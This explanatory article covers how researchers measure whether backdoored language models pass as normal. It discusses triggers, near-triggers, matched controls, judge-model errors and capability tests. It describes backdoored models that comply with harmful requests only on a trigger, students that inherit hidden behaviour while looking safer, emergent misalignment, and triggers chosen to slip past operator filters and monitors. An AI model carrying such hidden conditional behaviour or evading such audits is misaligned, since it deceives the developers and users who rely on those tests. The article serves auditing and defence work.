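# Measuring the stealth of modified language models: safety, capability and trigger specificity

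## What it means for a modified model to look normal

A language model generates text using a very large set of numerical weights. Training sets those weights, and anyone who has them can change them. Some changes make the model behave differently only when a particular word, phrase or topic appears in the input. Researchers call this hidden conditional behaviour a backdoor. Backdoors worry them because companies and developers routinely build on models that somebody else trained, and an ordinary test is unlikely to include the input that triggers the behaviour.

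Stealth is the degree to which a modified model passes for an unmodified one, and a model can pass on one measure while failing on another. It may refuse harmful requests as reliably as before but answer science questions less well. Or it may do both as well as before but misbehave when a user types something that only resembles its trigger. Researchers therefore measure these properties separately, and each result depends on which inputs the evaluator chose and which model they used for comparison.

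### A harmless example

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess, which the models learned to ignore. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the models answer Lima. But when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the same question, they agree with the user and answer Quito.

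The phrase is the trigger, the condition in the input that switches on the changed behaviour. The agreement with a wrong suggestion is the payload. Any input without the trigger is a clean input, even a request for help with breaking into a website. Triggers need not be fixed phrases. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies in which the trigger was a writing style, a punctuation mark or a mention of events after the model's release.

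Khilar describes each model with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 96 triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of 96 untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. It stays at about 0.88, so an owner who tests the model on ordinary questions has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Here, a modified model is any language model whose weights somebody changed so that it responds to a trigger. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, which shifts a great many weights without anyone choosing their individual values. In direct editing, the editor computes new values for a few weights and writes them in. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between attacks through the training data and attacks that edit the parameters. An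 evaluator can use the same tests for both methods, but they differ mostly in where to expect side effects. Fine-tuning can change tone, answer format or readiness to refuse across all kinds of prompts. The side effects of an edit depend on what else the edited weights contribute to, which may be hard to predict.

### The grid of test conditions

An evaluator can vary whether a request is harmful or benign, and whether it comes with the trigger, a near-trigger or neither. A near-trigger resembles the trigger, such as part of the phrase or a paraphrase. Khilar uses decoys that share some of the trigger's wording, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", and the model should still answer honestly after them.

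| | With the trigger | With a near-trigger | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Attack success, if the payload is a harmful answer | Specificity: does the model still refuse? | Clean-input safety: the clean harmful-response rate |
| Benign request | Attack success, if the payload concerns ordinary requests; otherwise, whether the trigger disturbs ordinary answers | Specificity: does the model still answer normally? | Utility retention, and refusals of harmless requests |

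Attack success can therefore be in either row. In the Peru example it is in the lower row. It is in the upper row for another model that Souly and colleagues studied, a version of Meta's open-weight chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that refuses harmful requests unless the trigger accompanies them. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's responses, classified the answers as compliance or refusal. One modified model complied with 96% of the harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all of those without it. It refused 93% of those with near-triggers.

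This model has an ASR of 96% and a clean harmful-response rate of zero. Its false activation rate on near-triggers, the share of those inputs that produce the payload without the true trigger, is 7%. An evaluator who had filled in only the first and last columns of the grid would have found no misbehavior without the trigger. The false activation rate can be calculated across both columns that lack the true trigger, but it is better to report the two figures separately, because ordinary text seldom resembles the trigger and many easy cases would dilute the difficult ones.

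The term "clean accuracy" continues to cause confusion because papers use it for different measurements. Khilar uses it for the share of correct answers to benign questions. Souly and colleagues test a payload that switches the output from English to German, and there it means the share of untriggered outputs that do not switch. In their safety experiment, it means the share of untriggered harmful requests that the model refuses. Makhlouf and colleagues define it generally as correct predictions divided by all clean inputs, but in their safety experiment the clean inputs are also harmful requests, and a refusal counts as correct.

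Makhlouf and colleagues define clean accuracy as the share of untriggered harmful requests that a model refuses. They report 98.7% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 78.9% for Mistral-7B, which means that Mistral-7B failed to refuse about one such request in five. They interpret the gap as a difference in how well the models preserve normal task performance, but these figures measure safety and leave open whether Mistral-7B lost any skill at ordinary tasks. To know whether Mistral-7B became less safe, one would also need its refusal rate before the modification.

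### Why one comparison is not enough

Few figures in the grid mean much without a baseline. The obvious one is the reference model, which is the same model before modification. Comparing the two gives the total change, which is what a customer who expected the original would experience. This comparison also gives utility retention, the share of the reference model's capability that the modified model keeps on clean inputs.

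The total change does not reveal its cause, however. Fine-tuning on almost any narrow set of examples can cost a model some of its general ability, with or without a trigger. To isolate the trigger, researchers need a matched control, a model that went through the same procedure without the data or change that creates the trigger. For an edited model, that would be the same editing procedure applied to some neutral content. If M, R and C stand for the scores of the modified model, the reference model and the matched control on one test, then

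M − R = (C − R) + (M − C).

The first bracket is the effect of the procedure and the second is what the trigger adds, provided that the control really is matched.

Souly and colleagues published the three scores together for the Llama model, with 100 questions per test. ARC tests school science, and PIQA tests everyday physical common sense. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound harmful, and its score here is the share the model refuses, so lower is better. The differences in the last three columns are calculated from their figures.

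| Test | Reference (R) | Control (C) | Modified (M) | M − R | C − R | M − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.20 | −0.45 | +0.25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.54 | −0.30 | −0.43 | +0.13 |
| PIQA | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.69 | −0.07 | −0.18 | +0.11 |
| XSTest refusals | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.39 | +0.33 | +0.23 | +0.10 |

The modified model scored 20 points lower on ARC-Easy than the reference model, keeping 79% of its score, but 25 points higher than the control. Comparing it only with the reference would suggest that the backdoor reduced the model's ability, while comparing it only with the control would suggest an improvement. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to fine-tuning on free-form answers, after which the model had trouble replying with the letter of a multiple-choice option. That part of the loss comes from ordinary fine-tuning, not the trigger.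 They also suggest that the modified model kept more ability than the control because its training data were more varied.

If that is right, the control was not well matched. The two sets of training data seem to have differed in more than the trigger, because the modified model also saw examples of refusals that the control, as far as the description of the set-up shows, did not. The last column therefore mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of different data. It also compares only one model of each kind, and with 100 questions, a gap of 11 points, as on PIQA, could well be chance. The large losses in both fine-tuned models are less likely to be due to chance.

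The column with the trigger needs a baseline too, since an unmodified model will sometimes produce the payload by accident. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, using a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. With the trigger sentence inserted, the unmodified classifier assigned 6.21% of the reviews to the attacker's chosen class, and the modified one assigned 95.97%. A baseline of 6% hardly matters next to 96%, but a baseline would matter a good deal for a weak trigger, or for a payload that many models are already prone to, such as agreeing with the user.

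### Normal to whom

Whether a model looks normal also depends on who is looking and what they can see. Yang and colleagues distinguish between observers who use a system and those who deploy it.

A user sees only the responses to their own inputs. Those come almost entirely from the last column of the grid, mostly from its lower cell, so the model looks normal as long as it stays useful and does not start behaving oddly. The main risk of exposure is that a user activates the trigger by accident, which can happen when the trigger is made of everyday words and the user writes something similar.

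The operator runs the system and sees all users' inputs, so it can filter them before they reach the model. Yang and colleagues describe a filter that deletes each word of a text in turn and uses a language model to measure how much more predictable the rest becomes. The increase is large when the deleted word is a rare, meaningless one inserted as a trigger, so the filter catches it easily. A natural sentence gets past such a filter, but users may type it by accident, so the same property that hides the modification from the operator can expose it to users.

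Operators can also monitor a model's responses, in which case a natural-looking input is not enough to make the model look normal. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that checks, while the model is in use, how often its output departs from the predictions of a second, "draft" model. The operator can then quarantine suspicious queries or send them for further checks. Most of the detector's false alarms come from clean queries with short answers, and it can miss the payload when the draft model predicts the same triggered behaviour.

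An auditor has access to the model's weights. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) places the audit before adoption, when a practitioner has downloaded a model from a public hub or paid a third party to train one. In Khilar's study, the auditor has the suspect model, its base model and at least five clean fine-tunes of that base. The auditor looks for traces of the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model, so good behaviour on clean inputs does not protect it from detection.

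None of these observers knows the trigger, so they cannot fill all six cells of the grid as the researcher who built the model can. An auditor cannot measure attack success at all and can only guess at near-triggers. The reference model may be available if the supplier named it truthfully, but the auditor has to approximate a matched control. Even Khilar's clean fine-tunes, made with full knowledge of the recipe, were not an exact match, since they used eight examples per fact and the modified models used twelve. Published stealth scores therefore depend on the builder's knowledge, and an outside examiner usually cannot reproduce them.

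### Two old metrics and a benign use

The field began with a simpler view of what it means to look normal. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), most studies adopted the assumptions of BadNets, a 2017 study of image classifiers, in which the attacker controls the training and the end user can only test the finished model on held-out data. If no one else examines the model, two measures are enough. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), an early study of text models, reported the attack success rate on 300 triggered reviews per trigger sentence and the accuracy on the untouched test set. *BadNL* (2020) reported the same two measures and compared the modified classifier with one trained only on clean examples.

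That one comparison was reasonable for a classifier trained from scratch. An untrained classifier can do nothing, so there is no earlier version worth testing, and the clean-trained classifier serves as both reference and control. Today's language models are already capable when somebody modifies them, so the reference and the control are now separate models. Reporting has been slower to change, although Yang and colleagues criticised the two-metric habit in 2021. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), a study of defences, still treats accuracy on clean inputs as the measure of an attack's stealth. That measure covers the BadNets user's held-out test set but not the near-trigger column or the other observers.

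These definitions don't require bad intentions. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study triggers that a model's owner installs openly, for example to switch on a stricter refusal mode, unlock answers for authorised users or make the model identify itself. They formally describe a model that gives a specified response when the trigger is present and the base model's response otherwise, a description that would fit an attack equally well. They tested four such behaviours on four models. On average, the intended behaviour appeared on 97% of inputs with the trigger and fewer than 2% of inputs without it. The lowest rate with the trigger was 82%, for access control on Gemma-2-9B.

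Errors have different consequences for a safety trigger. If it fails to fire, a harmful answer may get through, while a false activation means an unnecessary refusal. The evidence has familiar gaps, though. Li and colleagues list activation with the trigger, activation without it and general capability as their measures, but not activation on near-triggers. They describe the capability scores as nearly identical across the four behaviours, yet on SST-2, a sentiment classification test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86 with the safety trigger and 0.72 with the access-control trigger. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, all sixteen combinations of model and behaviour scored exactly 0.50. Guessing on a two-way question would give the same score, so RTE could not show a loss of capability in these models.

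## Safety tests without the trigger

When the payload is a harmful answer, the first thing to check is whether the model still refuses harmful requests without the trigger. The usual test takes N harmful requests and sends each one twice, once as written and once with the trigger added. Let yᵢ be the response to request i without the trigger and yᵢ* the response with it, and let H equal 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Then

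clean harmful-response rate = (1/N) × Σ H(yᵢ)

triggered harmful-response rate = (1/N) × Σ H(yᵢ*)

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, use the same formulas under the names Clean ASR and Trigger ASR. Trigger ASR is the attack success rate for this kind of payload. In Clean ASR, "clean" again means only that the trigger is absent. The requests are still harmful, so a low rate is good.

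An evaluator needs both rates. Suppose that someone sends 200 harmful requests to a reference model and to two modified models, A and B.

| | Harmful responses without the trigger | Harmful responses with the trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 0 points |
| Model A | 80 (40%) | 90 (45%) | 5 points |
| Model B | 10 (5%) | 90 (45%) | 40 points |

Both modified models have an ASR of 45% with the trigger. Model A also answers two in five harmful requests without it, so the trigger adds little. Model A has suffered a general loss of safety that any routine test would expose. Without the trigger, model B gives the same result as the reference model, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would see no difference between them.

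The reference model is again the baseline, both with and without the trigger. In Luo and colleagues' study, adding the trigger made almost no difference to the unmodified 3-billion-parameter model, which answered 33.0% of the requests harmfully without it and 32.5% with it.

### Choosing the requests and sampling the answers

The clean rate depends heavily on which requests the evaluator picks. That same unmodified model gave harmful answers to 19.5% of the untriggered requests in one public set and 54.1% in another. Luo and colleagues average five sets with equal weight, so choosing different sets would have changed the average they report.

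Some sets are also poorly made. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set, ask for bomb-making instructions. Other sets include questions that nobody could answer from the information given, which make a model look safer than it is, or questions about legal activities that models answer readily, which make it look less safe. Their own set, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories. They checked that leading models refused every prompt and that each prompt had a factual answer a grader could compare with the response. HarmBench, another common choice, includes its own grader and 400 test requests sorted by type of harm.

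Sending the same requests with and without the trigger keeps their difficulty constant. If the two conditions used different requests, the gap between the two rates could reflect differences between the requests rather than the trigger.

The evaluator must also decide how the model generates its answers. Luo and colleagues generate one response per request with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The test is then easy to repeat, but it usually misses a harmful answer that the model would give only one time in fifty.

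Random sampling can find such answers, but the share of responses that are harmful then differs from the share of requests that draw at least one harmful response. The second share grows with the number of samples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, shows that a judge's false alarms also accumulate with more samples. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, 20 safe responses to one request have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

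### How graders decide what is harmful

The simplest grader searches each response for refusal phrases such as "I can't" and counts every response without one as harmful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) still report this kind of attack success rate in *Safety Offset Learning*, but they add a harmfulness score from a judge model.

Classifiers such as HarmBench's and Meta's Llama Guard are language models fine-tuned for labelling. The HarmBench classifier takes a response and a description of the harmful behaviour, and labels whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Luo and colleagues use Llama Guard 3.

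StrongREJECT's grader also asks how useful the answer would be. A judge model first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

If a response doesn't refuse and is rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, its score is (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. An average score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that the model answered 30% of the requests. The rubric's wording also affects the score. The version in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, includes an instruction to give the higher rating when in doubt.

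Even human graders use different definitions of harm. StrongREJECT tests whether a response would help someone do harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail. A modified model that readily complies but gives useless instructions will score low on the first definition and high on the second.

### How scoring goes wrong

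Phrase matching can overstate or understate harm. Souly, Lu and colleagues compared graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.484 on average, the StrongREJECT rubric by 0.012 and the HarmBench classifier by 0.013. The phrase detector in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

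Grading refusals by keyword is a particular problem for modified models, because fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals. One of Luo and colleagues' fine-tuned models refuses a request about insurance fraud by answering that fraud is "illegal and unethical" and that nobody can get away with it. The answer contains neither an apology nor "I can't", so a grader that searches for those phrases would record it as harmful.

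Reading only the start of a response causes a related error. Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic made GPT-4 give harmful answers 43% of the time. The published example was cut short and looked like the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full responses they obtained contained nothing usable. A response can also open with a refusal and then comply. Evaluators should score the whole response and state any length limit.

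Judge models avoid some of these mistakes, but they disagree with one another. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on the same 596 responses, which human annotators had labelled. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that the annotators labelled harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the harmful-response rate an evaluator would have reported using each judge.

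| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, with a grading prompt | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with a grading prompt | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with a grading prompt | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

With the last judge, a model that answers almost half of all harmful requests would appear almost perfectly safe. Gao also found that harmless text around a harmful answer often changed the verdicts of the three prompted judges.

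Those three judges are small models using a short prompt that Gao didn't tune, and stronger judges do better. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran five prompted methods on one 27-billion-parameter model and compared them with the HarmBench classifier. On 400 human-labelled responses, the StrongREJECT rubric matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The best method, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It reached 92.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attempts as successful. JADES's developers built that dataset, which might have favoured it, but it also came first on a second dataset.

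*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives much worse figures. It has human labels for 6,642 responses. On a balanced subset of these, four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, did little better than chance. Even on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to requests that used no attack, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time. However, the labellers saw only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The figures therefore describe performance on difficult cases and would be too pessimistic for a typical safety test.

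Using a panel of judges does not reliably solve the problem, because in the same audit the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that a single judge can give different verdicts on a response and its paraphrase or translation. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared judges on 35,508 responses to reworded Chinese safety questions, and one judge flagged 68.88% of the safe responses as unsafe.

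False alarms matter most when harmful responses are rare, as one hopes they are without the trigger. In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If a modified model answered 5 of 100 requests harmfully and the same error rate applied, the classifier would flag those 5 and about 15 others, for a reported rate of 20%. Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both correct for false alarms by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. With the published precision of 0.835, this correction gives 17%, still more than three times the true rate. Precision falls as harmful responses become rarer, so the precision measured on one set of responses doesn't apply to another.

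The real error would probably be smaller, since plain refusals are easy to recognise. Even so, an evaluator should have people label a sample from each condition and calculate the judge's errors for each one. *Single Canonical Prompts* checked 185 responses this way, using a human annotator who couldn't see the judge's labels. The annotator and the judge agreed closely on which responses were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

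### Models that refuse too much

A model that refuses every request has a clean harmful-response rate of zero. To tell it apart from a safe and useful model, evaluators also send harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in *XSTest* (2023), a small hand-written set. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", an everyday computing task. XSTest also includes unsafe questions that use similar words, so a model can't do well on both kinds by reacting to the words alone.

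In the 2025 poisoning experiment, the modified Llama model refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger. It also refused far more of XSTest's harmless requests than the reference model did, which its users would have noticed.

The newer benchmark in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 580 prompts, 340 of them safe, and separates full refusals from partial ones. A yes-or-no grader has to count each partial refusal as either a refusal or an answer, which can hide a model's drift towards hedged and incomplete answers.

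### A student that looks safer than before

An October 2026 study by Luo and colleagues shows how misleading a low clean rate can be. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own responses and a teacher model gives feedback on each token, which moves the student towards what the teacher would have written. Developers have started using this method to train models to refuse harmful requests. Luo and colleagues used a teacher with a backdoor and included the teacher's trigger in a small share of the student's training prompts.

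They tested each model on the same harmful requests with and without the trigger. The table gives averages over the five sets for the setting where the trigger was in 3% of the prompts and the teacher and student were the same size.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3B teacher | 4.4% | 87.8% |
| 3B student before distillation | 33.0% | 32.5% |
| 3B student after distillation | 3.5% | 66.1% |
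| 7B teacher | 1.1% | 94.4% |
| 7B student before distillation | 16.5% | 16.2% |
| 7B student after distillation | 0.1% | 49.7% |

Both students became much safer by the usual test. Without the trigger, the 3B student's rate of harmful answers fell from about one in three to about one in thirty, but with the trigger it is now two in three. Luo and colleagues conclude that a student can look better aligned in a standard safety evaluation and still inherit the hidden behaviour. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) also reports that backdoors can pass from teacher to student, although it covers only text and a limited range of model sizes.

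Luo and colleagues do not describe a matched control, which would be a student that learned from a teacher without a backdoor. Their 1% setting is a partial substitute. After the same amount of training, the 3B student in that setting had almost equal rates with the trigger (2.4%) and without it (2.3%), so the extra triggered prompts account for the difference in the 3% setting. With longer training, however, the 1% student's triggered rate reached about 67% while its clean rate stayed low, so tests without the trigger would not have revealed the change.

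The safety gain is less certain than it looks, because all five test sets contain only harmful requests. Without a test such as XSTest, nobody can tell whether the students also began to refuse harmless ones. The triggered rate also needs careful interpretation. In both triggered answers that Luo and colleagues print as examples, the student invents a meaning for the trigger word and gives empty advice based on it. Such answers show that the student no longer refuses, but a StrongREJECT grader would probably score them low for usefulness.

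### Misbehaviour that harmful requests don't reveal

Some modified models misbehave even when the user has asked for nothing harmful. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, such a model can still refuse direct harmful requests, so its clean harmful-response rate may look normal. Researchers instead ask it open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and measure how often its answers are misaligned.

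Betley and colleagues had already found one case in which the misalignment depended on the input. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this dependence systematically in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), sampling 100 answers to each of eight open questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Under the standard test, less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from below 2.1% to 31.2%.

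Nobody intended to give these models a trigger, but the request for Python formatting acted as one because it resembled the insecure-code examples. In a related experiment, the examples were poisonous fish recipes, and the prompt's topic acted as the trigger. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

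Formatting is also the trigger for a model from another 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. The model takes on the persona of Adolf Hitler when the prompt demands a particular answer format. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, such models gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time with the format instruction and behaved normally without it.

Further training on harmless conversations reduces the effect but may not remove it. After 10,000 of these conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained only on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or about ten in 2,400 over three training runs. The unmodified model gave no misaligned answers. An evaluator who took one greedy answer to each question would very probably have missed the remaining misalignment.

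### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

A rise in the clean harmful-response rate doesn't prove that someone installed a backdoor. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) follows their set-up with Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.30 on harmful requests, and two larger Qwen2.5 models scored 0.20 and 0.22. All three scores were substantially higher than before fine-tuning.

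In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost much of their safety after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, though less than after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Wang and colleagues found only a modest loss from ordinary harmless data in their setting, and they note that some datasets in earlier studies included examples that content moderation flags. They also found that other data containing nothing harmful can cause a large loss. Because the loss varies this much, an evaluator has to measure it with the procedure and type of data in question rather than subtract a standard amount for fine-tuning.

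According to *DataShield* (2026), the models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally after fine-tuning on harmless data, but are more inclined to comply. If so, a test of whether a model recognises harmful requests could give a normal result even though the model has become less likely to refuse them.

Evaluators need a matched control here too. If a modified model's clean rate rises from 2% to 12% and the control's rises to 11%, nearly all of the increase comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues ran such a comparison with GPT-4.1, training one group of models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes and a control group on secure code. Both groups gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. When the prompt mentioned teaching materials, the first group's rate rose to 7.1% and the control group's stayed near zero, so neither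 the prompt alone nor fine-tuning on code alone can explain the difference.

*Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (Chen, Zhang and Pei, 2025) likewise claims that its directly edited models remain safe on normal queries.

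## Capability tests without the trigger

To measure utility retention, an evaluator gives the modified model and the reference model the same ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and compares their scores.

### Differences and ratios

An evaluator can express utility retention as a difference, M − R, or as a ratio, M / R, where M and R are again the two models' scores. Results from knowledge editing, which rewrites individual facts in a model's weights, show how much the two measures can differ. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, applied sequences of edits to Llama2-7B and retested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In the table, ROME and MEMIT are editing methods, and the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

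| Edits | Test | R | M | M − R | M / R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with MEMIT | MMLU | 45.9% | 44.3% | −1.6 points | 97% |
| 100 with MEMIT | GSM8K | 14.4% | 9.9% | −4.5 points | 68% |
| 50 with ROME | MMLU | 45.9% | 27.0% | −18.9 points | 59% |
| 50 with ROME | GSM8K | 14.4% | 4.2% | −10.2 points | 29% |

After the ROME edits, the MMLU score fell by more points than the GSM8K score, but the GSM8K score fell by a larger proportion. After the MEMIT edits, the GSM8K score fell by 4.5 points, almost a third of its original value. A model that started at 90% and lost 4.5 points would keep 95% of its score.

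A plain ratio also counts lucky guesses as retained capability. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The model that scored 27.0% kept 59% of its original score but hardly any of its knowledge. Subtracting the guessing score g from both the modified model's score M and the original score R gives (M − g) / (R − g), which is only about 10% here. This correction is meaningful only while the model still picks an option. After 100 ROME edits, the same model scored below 0.1% because it had stopped producing usable text.

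Either figure can mislead, so it is best to publish M and R themselves and to check that R belongs to the right model. In the same study, the chat version of Llama2-7B appears to fall from 20.3% to 15.3% on GSM8K after a single ROME edit. But at every number of ROME edits, its scores on all four benchmarks are within half a point of the edited base model's. Some of the base model's results may have been reported under the chat model's name, in which case most of the apparent loss is not real.

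### What the common tests measure and miss

MMLU mainly measures knowledge. An evaluator can score it from the option letter alone, so a good score does not show that the model still writes coherent paragraphs. It is also too easy for the strongest models, which routinely exceed 90% according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). Developers have started to leave it out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it cautions that a developer may have other reasons for omitting a test. However, researchers usually modify much smaller models, whose MMLU scores can still rise or fall. Mistral-7B, for example, scores 62%.

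GSM8K requires several steps of written reasoning, so one early mistake can make the final answer wrong. That may be why the MEMIT edits changed GSM8K scores so much more than MMLU scores. GSM8K is too easy for current leading models, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) treats it as saturated. The paper found that, on most of the benchmarks it examined, wrong or ambiguous answer keys caused more than half of the apparent failures. A change of a point or two near the maximum score may therefore have little to do with arithmetic.

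Scores also depend on the filter that extracts the final answer from the model's output. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output by changing only this filter. If fine-tuning changes how a model words its conclusions, a strict filter can make this look like lost mathematical ability. The simplest way to tell whether this has happened is to read a sample of the failures.

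MT-Bench tests conversation using 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. A judge model rates the answers from 1 to 10. This can reveal problems that multiple-choice tests miss, such as rambling or ignoring the follow-up, but the average score is coarse. If every answer in one category became a full point worse, the average would fall by only 0.125. A small change in how the judge scores answers could hide that drop, and judge models share the weaknesses of safety graders.

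Perplexity needs neither questions nor a judge. The evaluator runs the model over a text of T tokens and records the probability pₜ that it gives each actual token, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) used perplexity to follow models through sequences of edits, some of which made them collapse. Perplexity suits that purpose because a collapsed model assigns very low probability to ordinary text. But it averages over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill, so a model could lose its ability in chemistry with hardly any change in perplexity. Perplexity is also measured on existing text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

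Newer benchmarks are not always more sensitive. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calculates a saturation index that approaches 1 when the gaps between the top models are no larger than measurement noise. The index is 0.99 for LiveBench, 0.92 for the mathematics test MATH-500, and 0.22 for the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), reports that one such study found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, including 42.9% of those less than two years old.

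This index compares leading models with one another, whereas an auditor compares one model with its own earlier version. A saturated test can still reveal a large loss, and a test that is too hard can be as uninformative as one that is too easy. In data from Li, Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 XL scored 21.0% on MMLU both before and after 1,000 edits with a method called MEND. That is perfect retention, but the model was already guessing before the edits. A small loss is most likely to show on a test where the reference model scores well above guessing and well below the ceiling.

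### The task used for the modification and other tasks

Unlike a classifier, a general language model has many tasks, and a modified model usually looks best on the task used to modify it. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined this with models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. Each modified model had a trigger that affected one of four classification tasks. The researchers tested each model without the trigger on that task, the other three, and German-to-English translation.

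Nine of the twelve models were more accurate on the target task than before modification. Kandpal and colleagues attribute this to the clean examples of the task in the training data. Translation became worse in eleven of the twelve. The table shows the results for the 6-billion-parameter models. Its translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Target task | Accuracy on that task, before → after | Translation (BLEU), before → after | Translation retained |
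|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.92 → 0.91 | 28.5 → 11.8 | 41% |
| News topic | 0.82 → 0.77 | 28.5 → 19.0 | 67% |
| Encyclopedia category | 0.75 → 0.94 | 28.5 → 19.9 | 70% |
| Question type | 0.54 → 0.86 | 28.5 → 20.6 | 72% |

The first model lost one point on sentiment but more than half of its translation score, so an evaluator who tested only sentiment would have missed the larger loss. Kandpal and colleagues report that most of their models kept at least 75% of the original performance on the other tasks. This percentage can overstate how much ability remains because it doesn't account for guessing. Two of the 2.7-billion-parameter models fell from 66% to 52% on sentiment, which counts as 79% retention but is only two points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

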